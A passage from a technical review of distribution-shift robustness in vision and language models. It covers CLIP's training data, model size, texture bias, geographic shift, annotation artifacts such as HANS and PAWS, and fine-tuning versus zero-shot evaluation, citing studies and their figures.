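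Fang and colleagues used earlier work to rule out the number of training images as the cause of effective robustness. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had trained models on random subsets of a dataset and found that using fewer images lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. This suggests that training on 400 million images from ImageNet's source would raise a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

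To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural text. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, where they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 images. They trained one model on the images and text with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary labels. The two models followed roughly the same line on the shifted tests, and neither came close to the original CLIP's robustness. Starting from the original CLIP's text part raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

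The models in this experiment were weak. The best version trained with captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches of the same classes, so the experiment would have missed a benefit that appears only in stronger models.

A second experiment approached the question from the other side. Fang and colleagues took YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP's method was known to produce robust models, and removed almost all the language:

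1. They pretrained a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, which trains it to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture.
2. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the 1.7 million pictures whose text matched exactly one class.
3. They fine-tuned the network on those pictures with the class names as ordinary labels.

The resulting network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for ImageNet models. A network can therefore gain this robustness from the pictures without learning from sentences.

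The other two candidates, test-time wording and contrastive training, also failed. In more than a hundred trials with different wordings, any increase in effective robustness came with a large loss of accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect. Networks pretrained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness, and they attribute the effect to its diversity. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second, because they changed the source of the pictures from ImageNet to YFCC but did not vary diversity while holding everything else fixed. A broad collection could help because the network learns features that work on unfamiliar pictures, or because the collection already contains pictures like those in the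 test.

### Removing the similar pictures

CLIP's developers searched their training data for test images. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But the search covered only duplicates and near-duplicates, and a model could also benefit from training on a different sketch of the same kind of dog.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the title's question by removing training pictures and retraining CLIP from scratch. They started with about 200 million pictures from LAION, a set of web images, and added ImageNet's training pictures. They measured how similar two pictures were by the angle between their representations in an existing CLIP model, which reflects both content and style.

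The researchers had to decide how much of LAION to remove, since a larger collection will almost always contain something closer to any given test picture. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that. The remaining collection was still more than a hundred times larger than ImageNet, but it had no picture closer to any test sketch than ImageNet's closest match.

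This removed 8.3 million similar pictures, about 4% of the total. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the similar pictures explained about 15% of CLIP's advantage on sketches. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

Three other test sets, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, consist of ordinary photographs. For each one, the procedure removed fewer than 300,000 pictures, and accuracy on that test set changed by less than half a percentage point. CLIP's results on them therefore do not depend on having seen near-copies.

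The sketch result has a major limitation, which the researchers acknowledged. They had removed sketches that closely resembled a test sketch, but the training set still contained sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP might have learned the general features of sketches from those and combined them with what it had learned about dogs from photographs. Testing this would require a reliable way to identify sketches so that all of them could be removed.

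Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine surface texture was still visible. They trained classifiers on part of the LAION labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation pictures assigned to a class belonged there.

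At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION pictures, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training pictures. The 2023 experiment left most of the LAION renditions in place. The version of its training set that excluded pictures similar to those in any of the six tests still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or about 12 million.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then used the classifiers to extract LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million natural pictures. CLIP models trained on it did much worse on renditions. The researchers conclude that examples from the test domain explain a significant part of CLIP's performance, and that web-scale training creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalization.

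The two experiments are compatible. CLIP benefits greatly from having seen many sketches, but it does not need to have seen a close match for each test sketch. A broad training set is still a real advantage for someone choosing a model, because it makes fewer pictures unfamiliar. But CLIP's scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are much weaker evidence that scale helps models cope with unfamiliar pictures than they first appeared to be.

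A model can do poorly on a test that its training data do not cover. CLIP's developers found almost no pictures in its training data that resembled MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP read 88% of the digits correctly, worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) similarly reports that, on new tasks, even very small distribution shifts can hurt large pretrained models such as CLIP.

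### Gains from size with the data held fixed

On ImageNet-C, larger networks were more robust even when the training data stayed the same, so pretraining data can't be the whole explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNets of up to 500 layers, all on ImageNet, and mean corruption error (mCE) fell with each increase in size. In the equal-odds calculation, higher accuracy on clean images did not account for all of ResNet-152's advantage over ResNet-50.

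*The Many Faces of Robustness* also has results that allow a direct comparison between more data and a larger network. The models in the last two rows each differ from the ResNet-50 in the first row in only one way.

| Model | ImageNet error | mCE | Error on real blurry photographs | ImageNet-R error | DeepFashion Remixed, OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 58.7% | 63.9% | 55.1 |
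| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 22.4% | 65.8 | 54.8% | 62.8% | 58.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 69.3 | 54.3% | 58.7% | 57.1 |

Adding data helped more with artificial corruptions, and enlarging the network helped more with renditions. They helped about equally on naturally blurry photographs. On clothing, the extra data gave the higher score, but neither change narrowed the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, because in-distribution scores rose by at least as much. The size of each change was arbitrary (ten times the labelled data and 2.4 times the parameters), so we can't use the table to rank data and size in general, but it is enough to reject the claim that only data matter.

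The effects of model size and pretraining data may also depend on each other. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Vision Models on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) report that image classifiers needed both a larger model and a larger pretraining set to improve on shifted data. They also found that a small learning rate during fine-tuning was critical, and that some strategies that raised in-distribution accuracy performed poorly under the shift. Djolonga and colleagues had earlier found that the advantage of their larger network generally grew with the size of the pretraining set.

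This suggests another explanation for the BERT results. BERT Large had three times as many parameters as BERT Base but was pretrained on the same text, which may have been too little for the extra parameters to help. Comparing a small and a large RoBERTa would test this, because both would be pretrained on the larger corpus. But Hendrycks and colleagues included only the large version, so their study cannot show whether size begins to help once a language model has more pretraining text.

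## The view that image and text tests contain different kinds of shift

Size helped image models most clearly on corrupted photographs, but the 2020 study of BERT and ALBERT didn't test corrupted text. It tested changes in a text's topic, genre, length or source newspaper. Size also brought little or no benefit to image models on comparable shifts, such as moving from one photo collection to another or photographing clothes under other conditions. In both fields, larger models may therefore cope better with some shifts but not others. The contrast between vision and language would then arise because researchers mostly tested image models on shifts where size helps and language models on shifts where it doesn't.

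### Texture bias

Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, the fine surface pattern of an object, while people rely more on its shape. A network with this texture bias may recognise a cat by its fur, which works on ordinary photographs, where cats usually have fur. But noise and blur damage fine detail while leaving the outline mostly intact, and an embroidered cat has a cat's outline but no fur. Relying on texture therefore lowers a network's accuracy on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

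Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which makes texture a poor guide to the label. Its error on the renditions in ImageNet-R fell to 58.5%, about the same as a ResNet-152 trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers suggest that larger networks and varied data augmentation both reduce texture bias, because both helped on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and real blurry photographs.

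That inference is indirect, because they did not measure which cues the larger networks used. Orhan's tests on pictures that mix shape and texture come closer to measuring this. In those tests, the widest Instagram-pretrained network relied on shape only slightly more than the narrowest.

### Storefronts and homes in other countries

A change of country is more like a change of topic in text, because the objects themselves change, not just their surface. In StreetView StoreFronts, a network sorts pictures of shops into 20 types of business. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on 200,000 North American pictures taken in 2019 with one camera system, then changed the camera, year or country one at a time. A ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of new pictures from the training source. The error rate was at most 28.6% with an older camera or an earlier year, but 56.7% in France. Hendrycks and colleagues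 point to France's noticeably different architecture and shop design.

None of the four augmentation methods they tried helped much. Error in France ranged from 55.4% to 59.3%, and the gap between France and the training source stayed between 28.6 and 29.5 points. The repainted photographs narrowed this gap by only 0.1 points, compared with 6.4 points for the gap on renditions. Reducing texture bias evidently does little to help a network with unfamiliar buildings. The study did not vary model size on this test, but later studies of geographic shift did.

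In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 image models on two collections of household objects from around the world, Dollar Street and GeoDE. They measured the difference in accuracy between Europe, where models did best, and Africa, where they did worst. ResNets had an average difference of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had larger differences of 17.0 and 6.5 points. Neither larger models nor more training data narrowed the difference. On average it grew, although the error bars were too wide to establish a trend.

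This measure has the same weakness as the generalization gap. A model that recognises almost nothing anywhere cannot show a large difference between regions, so the difference can grow because models improve. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose in Africa too, but only about half as fast as in Europe. The labels also match ImageNet's classes only roughly, which affects models restricted to those classes. On a picture of salt, such a model is marked correct only if it answers "salt shaker", which may lower measured accuracy for households that keep salt in something else.

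Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained CLIP-like models of three sizes, the largest with an image network of about 600 million parameters, on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so training on the smaller datasets repeated each example many times. With every dataset, the regional difference on GeoDE was smaller for the middle-sized model than for the smallest (3.2 points against 4.7, 4.0 against 5.5, and 2.8 against 4.4). But the largest model was about 95% accurate on GeoDE, which leaves little room for regions to differ.

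Dollar Street has more room for improvement, since the largest model misclassified about half of the pictures. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy across households by income. With 100 billion training pairs, the difference between income groups was 29.0 points for the smallest model, 30.4 for the middle one and 32.1 for the largest. Larger models did not consistently reduce the difference with smaller datasets either.

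New training examples can reduce regional differences much more. When Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on Dollar Street pictures, the regional difference on Dollar Street fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. It also fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points on GeoDE, which they had not used for retraining. Large web collections may not supply enough such examples. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) analyses the captions of common things such as houses and roads in three widely used image-text datasets and reports that they represent the world's regions very unevenly. Training a larger model on the same pictures does not add examples from the underrepresented regions.

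### Cues left by the people who wrote the examples

Some text tests remove annotation artifacts rather than changing topic or style. These artifacts are cues that people leave by accident when they write examples for a dataset. The writers of MNLI and SNLI received a sentence and wrote others to fit each label, and their habits made certain words and patterns predictive of the label. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" suggests a contradiction. Sentences that follow from the first one also tend to reuse its words.

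*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the training pattern, in which "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" implies "The doctor mentioned the manager". The paper defines overlap as the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first, which is 100% here.

HANS, the test set that breaks this pattern, contains the pair "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". Overlap is again five out of five, and the five words appear side by side in the first sentence. A model that answers "implies" whenever overlap is high gets this pair wrong, because in the first sentence the actors saw the tourists. To get it right, the model must identify "the actors" as the subject of "saw" and "the manager" as part of the clause about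 advising.

The words and grammar in this pair are ordinary, but the test is out-of-distribution because overlap no longer predicts the label. This is a different problem from recognizing a French shopfront or a cartoon cat.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, and averaged results over five runs per model. They trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, and trained on QQP (Quora question pairs) and tested on PAWS. A typical PAWS pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". These questions use the same words but have different meanings, whereas QQP pairs with the same words are nearly always paraphrases.

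| Model | MNLI → HANS | QQP → PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base without pretraining | 67.9% → 49.9% | 83.0% → 40.6% |
| BERT Base | 84.5% → 62.5% | 90.8% → 36.1% |
| BERT Large | 86.2% → 71.4% | 91.3% → 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4% → 74.1% | 91.5% → 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1% → 77.1% | 89.0% → 39.5% |

BERT Large beat BERT Base by 8.9 points on HANS, but by only 1.7 points on MNLI. This clear gain from size in language was found in the same year as the study that reported none. BERT Large also scored higher on HANS than its improved MNLI accuracy would predict, which is about 65.6% by the equal-odds calculation. That estimate is rough because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two. Liu and colleagues later found that size brought no average benefit in inference, but the results are compatible because they averaged HANS with several other test sets.

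The RoBERTa rows compare two sizes of a model pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT, a comparison missing from the 2020 study of BERT and ALBERT. If size needed more pretraining text before it could help, moving from Base to Large should have improved RoBERTa more than BERT. On HANS, RoBERTa Large scored 3.0 points higher than RoBERTa Base, exactly what the equal-odds calculation predicts. On PAWS, RoBERTa Large scored lower than RoBERTa Base, but its results varied widely between runs.

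Tu and colleagues attribute the gains on HANS to a small number of counterexamples in the training data. MNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first does not imply the second. They proposed that pretrained models learn more from such rare pairs than other models do. To test this, they ranked all the pairs without an implication by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap first. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, but it did not change when they removed the same number of pairs at random. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa Large did slightly better than the rest.

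Pretraining had therefore not taught the models to ignore word overlap in general, and they still needed examples in which overlap misleads. The same explanation fits PAWS, where the table shows no reliable benefit from size and every score is below 50%. QQP has only 247 similar counterexamples among 364,000 pairs, and the pattern in PAWS is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 12,000 HANS examples, all of them quickly reached 100% accuracy on the rest of HANS. With the same number of PAWS examples, the models struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

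The problem persists in much larger language models, and every model that Gupta and colleagues tested in 2023 did badly on PAWS. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested instruction following in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on data with a spurious cue. At 90% spuriousness, ordinary fine-tuning gave 33.8%, 33.4% and 31.4% accuracy respectively. The largest model did best with DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, while the smallest did best with KTO, which trains on answers marked good or bad. This is only one task, but accuracy on it did not rise steadily with size over a 23-fold range.

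### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two ways a model can fail under distribution shift. It can fail to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training source, as when a model that learned to tell cats from dogs in daytime photographs is tested on night-time ones. It can also learn a bias in its dataset. If 90% of the cats in training were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, the model may go wrong when those proportions reverse, although it has seen both animals in both settings. Cohen-Wang et al. call a shift "out-of-support" if it includes inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training source, and "in-support" otherwise.

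They argue that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias, and they prove this for a simple linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that all the training inputs lie in a subspace *W*, so that some features never vary from zero. Each training step changes the weights by a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so it cannot alter the part of the weights at right angles to *W*. Training therefore ends at

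$$\hat{w} = w^*_{W} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ outside *W*, and pretraining determines those weights. The second term contributes nothing for a test input inside *W*, so the classifier gives the same answer with or without pretraining, but the answers can differ for an input outside *W*.

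Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested the idea on real networks by altering ImageNet. They created two in-support shifts, one by biasing the training pictures with tints that matched the labels and the other by changing how often each class appeared. They also created two shifts that required extrapolation, one by giving the test pictures a tint absent from training and the other by turning them upside down. Pretrained vision transformers had almost no effective robustness on the in-support shifts but substantial effective robustness on the extrapolation shifts.

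They saw a similar pattern in existing test sets. They trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet pictures from each shifted set and used it to find the shifted pictures that could pass for ImageNet ones. Only 162 of about 51,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions passed. Across 55 pretrained models, average effective robustness was much higher on the remaining sketches and renditions than on the ones that passed. Reweighting the pictures so that both groups were equally difficult reduced the difference but did not remove it.

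Changing the labelled data did help with bias. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour. A pretrained CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole collection had little effective robustness on the group where it did worst. It had high accuracy and effective robustness when fine-tuned instead on just 64 pictures, half of them copies of the others with the hair colour changed.

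Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that neither more pretraining data nor larger models can overcome dataset bias. Their evidence supports the claim about pretraining better than the claim about size, because their theorem compares different starting points for one classifier and their experiments on altered ImageNet pictures used networks of a single size. BERT Large's gain on HANS is evidence against the claim about size, since overlap in MNLI is a dataset bias and a larger model with the same pretraining text handled it better.

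They reconcile their view with the HANS results by noting that when counterexamples are very rare, the model has to extrapolate from a handful of cases. In their own tests, pretraining began to help against the misleading tint when only about a tenth of the training pictures had a random tint. But this makes the difference between bias and extrapolation a matter of degree.

### Changes missing from a model's view of the text

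*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) makes another distinction, specific to text. A language model works with a numerical representation of a text, which loses some of the information in the words. Other relevant facts, such as what the writer intended, may be missing from the text itself. Lin and colleagues call a shift in either kind of missing information unobservable.

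Researchers often estimate performance on a new source by giving more weight to the training examples that resemble it. That corrects only for differences that the representation captures. Lin and colleagues show that the remaining error in the estimate has a limit:

$$|\text{error}| \le \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

Here $\sigma$ is how poorly the captured information predicts the model's loss, and $\nu$ grows with the captured difference between the two sources. Researchers can calculate both from data. $C_Y$ describes how much the missing information would help predict the loss, $C_D$ describes how much it would help tell the sources apart, and $\rho$ describes how closely those two contributions are related. Nobody can observe these three directly, so researchers have to try a range of plausible values.

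Lin and colleagues applied this to GPT-4.1's performance on competition mathematics. One new test set changed surface details of known problems, such as the numbers, and another changed the logic needed to solve them. The usual estimate was too optimistic for both, especially for changed logic. They then compared several ways of representing the problems, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-4.1 itself. All of them worked about equally well for surface changes. For changed logic, missing information mattered least with GPT-4.1's representation, while most of the others barely distinguished the new problems from the old ones.

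This suggests that larger language models could be more robust to some shifts by representing differences that smaller models miss. But GPT-4.1 differs from BERT in its data and training as well as its size, so the comparison does not isolate size. A larger model also would not help where the text never contained the missing information. In one of their datasets, for example, readers rated how positive a sentence seemed, and the shift was in how positive its writer had meant it to be.

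### Naming the kind of shift in advance

If researchers sort shifts into kinds only after seeing the results, the sorting can fit any results. Hendrycks and colleagues saw larger networks improve on certain tests and inferred that those networks have less texture bias, so the same improvements cannot also confirm the explanation. The gains on real blurry photographs are better evidence, because the researchers collected those photographs to check the results on artificial blur.

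The classifier that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used partly answers this objection, because it sorts pictures without using any pretrained model's score. But it placed 8,080 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 pictures in the out-of-support group, and pretrained models had very little effective robustness on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these pictures still look much like ImageNet's and may be harder. This is consistent with their theory, under which pretraining can help only with extrapolation and doesn't always do so. The theory therefore rules out a benefit on some shifts but doesn't predict which of the others will show one.

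The distinction is also a poor guide to where size helps. Testing on IMDb after training on SST-2 requires extrapolation, because IMDb reviews are far longer than anything in SST-2, but BERT Large lost more accuracy on this test than BERT Base did. HANS tests for a dataset bias, and BERT Large did much better on it. In images, larger networks did better on renditions but not consistently on the homes of poorer households, although both contain things that are rare in the training data. A fair test of this view would compare language models that differ only in size on a shift defined by a rule fixed in advance, such as a set rate of misspellings.

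## The view that fine-tuning and small models hid the benefit in language

In their 2020 study, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned every pretrained model on labelled data from one source. One of those models, BERT Large, has only 340 million parameters. People now mostly use prompts, not fine-tuning, to give large language models new tasks. If larger models learn more general features in pretraining, full fine-tuning on a single dataset could hide those features in test results, and models of BERT's size may have few of them. The 2020 finding would then apply to small fine-tuned models and be weak evidence about larger, prompted ones.

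Fine-tuning could hide a benefit of scale by teaching the model cues that work only in the training dataset. A classifier trained on IMDb might learn that "8/10" marks a positive review, which doesn't help with restaurant reviews that contain no scores. Fine-tuning could also damage general features learned in pretraining, because the same parameters serve many purposes and a change that helps with film reviews can make the model worse on other text.

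Researchers can tell these two accounts apart by freezing the pretrained parameters and training only a small part on top, such as a new output layer. Robustness should survive if the problem is erosion of the pretrained features, but it should still fall if the problem is dataset-specific cues, because a new output layer can learn those cues from intact features.

### Image models before and after adaptation

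In 2021, CLIP's developers ran a test of this kind by keeping the image network fixed and training a linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labelled training pictures. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven natural shifts fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. It barely changed on two sets of video frames and rose noticeably only on ImageNetV2, which closely follows the original ImageNet. Erosion of the image network's pretrained features cannot explain these results, because the network never changed. The developers also trained classifiers on 1 to 128 labelled pictures per class, and CLIP's effective robustness shrank as the number of pictures grew.

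Part of that fading comes from the measure, because the baseline rises with in-distribution accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues give the line for ordinary models on ImageNetV2 as

$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = 0.9225\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) - 0.4896$$

This baseline predicts 64.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 76.2% on ImageNet, and 75.8% for a model with 85.4%. The adapted CLIP would therefore have to gain 11.6 points on ImageNetV2 to keep its original effective robustness. But its accuracy fell on four of the other shifts, so the rising baseline can't be the only reason it lost effective robustness.

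Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data to see when it disappears. They mainly used BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT (a Google collection of about 300 million images), and fine-tuned them on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random parameters never had a significant amount.

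Larger networks reached higher peaks in effective robustness. Testing only the finished models on ImageNetV2 would have missed this benefit from size, which is the closest parallel in vision to the claim about BERT Large. However, accuracy on the shifted pictures was still rising while effective robustness fell from that peak, so a network stopped there would have made more errors on both the original and the shifted pictures than the finished one.

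Andreassen and colleagues also tested whether forgetting caused the loss of effective robustness, and found two pieces of evidence against it. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet until it reached 92% on CIFAR-10, by which time its ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, the network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but retained no more effective robustness than it had without them. The same rise and fall in effective robustness also appeared when they trained only the last layer.

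Fine-tuning changed which pictures the networks classified correctly. The ordinary models in the comparison all misclassified the same 4.8% or so of ImageNet's test pictures. The best BiT network classified 10% of these correctly at its peak, but by the end of fine-tuning its pattern of right and wrong answers resembled that of ordinary models.

### Question answering with and without fine-tuning

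The closest counterpart in text is a study by Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They evaluated more than 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. SQuAD served as the in-distribution dataset, and 15 others served as the shifted ones, including news articles, school exams, film plots and medical papers. They adapted the models in several ways:

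- In full fine-tuning, they added an output layer that marks the start and end of the answer, and trained all the parameters on SQuAD.
- In prompt fine-tuning, they added no layer and trained the model to write the answer.
- In few-shot versions of both, they used only 16 to 1,024 labelled examples.
- In in-context learning, they put one or four solved examples in the prompt and changed no parameters.
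- In zero-shot use, they gave the model only the passage and the question.

Fully fine-tuned models followed a single line relating SQuAD scores to scores on the shifted datasets, whatever their architecture. Zero-shot and in-context models were well above that line. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but about the same on the shifted datasets.

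To test the effect of size, Awadalla and colleagues compared fully fine-tuned BERT models with each other, and GPT-2 models with each other, so that design and pretraining text stayed fixed. Effective robustness, which adjusts for in-distribution scores, did not correlate strongly with the number of parameters. This agrees with the 2020 finding, but we would expect the same result if full fine-tuning hides the benefit of size, so it doesn't distinguish between the two readings.

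After few-shot prompt fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, which each have more than a billion parameters, were more robust than the smaller models. As the number of labelled examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the GPT models improved on SQuAD but lost effective robustness, much as CLIP did on ImageNet. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo differed in design from most of the smaller few-shot models, so Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or design explained their greater robustness.

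SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with text from web searches, provides another hint about size. Among the zero-shot and in-context models, only GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and OPT, with 175 billion, had an advantage there.

Awadalla and colleagues also tried methods such as LoRA and adapters, which train few parameters and freeze the rest. Models adapted this way were no more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. As with CLIP, keeping the pretrained parameters intact did not preserve robustness, so dataset-specific cues are the better explanation.

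Fine-tuning on SQuAD gives a model an advantage on SQuAD that it does not have elsewhere, whereas a zero-shot model has not been fine-tuned on any of the 16 datasets. A zero-shot model can therefore have a smaller gap between SQuAD and the shifted datasets without handling unfamiliar text any better. The two best models score equally on the shifted datasets, so they are equally useful there.

Liu and colleagues found contrary evidence in tests on inference and sentiment, where zero-shot performance lay on or below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning. The two studies used different tasks and baselines. In question answering, few-shot prompt fine-tuning was more robust than full fine-tuning, so a zero-shot model could be above the trend for full fine-tuning but not above the one for prompt-based fine-tuning.

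### Large language models on harder shifts

The shifts in the 2020 study may also have been too mild to show what larger models can do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of the field in general in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They found that SST and IMDb, a pair of datasets that many studies use, score 84.6 for similarity in meaning, on a scale where identical datasets score 100. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted ones. They chose shifted datasets that come from different sources, are dissimilar in meaning and cause a large drop in a fine-tuned model's score.

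The table compares three models on three of the tasks. T5-3B has 3 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned both T5 models on the first dataset in each group and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 zero-shot.

| Dataset | Smaller T5 | T5-3B | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment: Amazon reviews (ID)** | 90.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 |
| DynaSent (adversarial sentences) | 47.4 | 51.1 | 70.1 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 49.9 | 50.9 | 66.9 |
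| SST (film reviews) | 75.2 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| **Inference: MNLI (ID)** | 89.4 | 90.6 | 69.7 |
| ANLI (adversarial pairs) | 36.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| ContractNLI (contracts) | 37.1 | 44.6 | 37.4 |
| WANLI (pairs written by GPT-3) | 63.3 | 65.2 | 52.2 |
| **Question answering: SQuAD (ID)** | 93.1 | 94.4 | 83.7 |
| AdversarialQA | 51.2 | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| NewsQA | 63.8 | 66.4 | 54.8 |
| SearchQA | 37.5 | 34.8 | 63.7 |

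Across all five tasks, text-davinci-003 scored lower than the smaller fine-tuned models on every training dataset but higher on 9 of the 15 shifted ones. It scored far lower on all four datasets for finding names of people, places and organisations. Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuned models for familiar data and large language models for shifted data. This is reasonable advice for most of these tasks, but not for finding names.

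The comparison between the two T5 models is more relevant to the question of size because both were fully fine-tuned. On average, T5-3B scored 0.7 points higher than the smaller T5 on the three training datasets and 3.2 points higher on the nine shifted ones. On ANLI, T5-3B scored 46.0%, above the 39.4% that the equal-odds calculation predicts. So full fine-tuning does not always hide a benefit of scaling up.

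These gains come from single scores, and the choice of datasets may have inflated them. Yuan and colleagues chose shifted datasets on which a fine-tuned T5 did badly, and that model's sentiment scores are identical to those of the smaller T5 in the table. ImageNet-A has the same problem with ResNet-50. The bias is probably weaker in the language datasets, because Yuan and colleagues selected whole datasets rather than individual examples.

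Skipping fine-tuning did not help every model. T5-3B scored lower zero-shot than after fine-tuning on eight of the nine shifted datasets in the table. It lacked the training that makes text-davinci-003 good at following instructions, and if a model misinterprets the prompt, its scores won't reflect whatever general features it has.

Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, training time, labelled data and the number of trainable parameters to see how in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores move together. For most pairs of datasets, the relation was a straight line. From MNLI to ANLI it was V-shaped: as accuracy on MNLI improved, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then rose. They suggest that models first learn to rely on word overlap and later learn to ignore it. If so, a larger model could look less robust at one level of ability and more robust at a higher one. But accuracy on ANLI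 stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so this is weak evidence for a turning point.

### Fine-tuning newer models

Fine-tuning can make large language models less robust too. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that fine-tuning such models on natural language inference data raised in-distribution scores but caused a large drop on other inference datasets. Choosing more complex training examples improved results on the difficult datasets. The paper also found that recent models that generate text word by word were substantially more robust than encoders such as BERT, though the newer models differ from BERT in data and design as well as size.

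The damage is not always permanent. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested its other skills during training. The scores are averages over three runs, except those from before fine-tuning.

| Test | Before | 20 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 |
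| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 61.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 |
| LCB (programming) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 94.4 | 49.8 | 81.4 |

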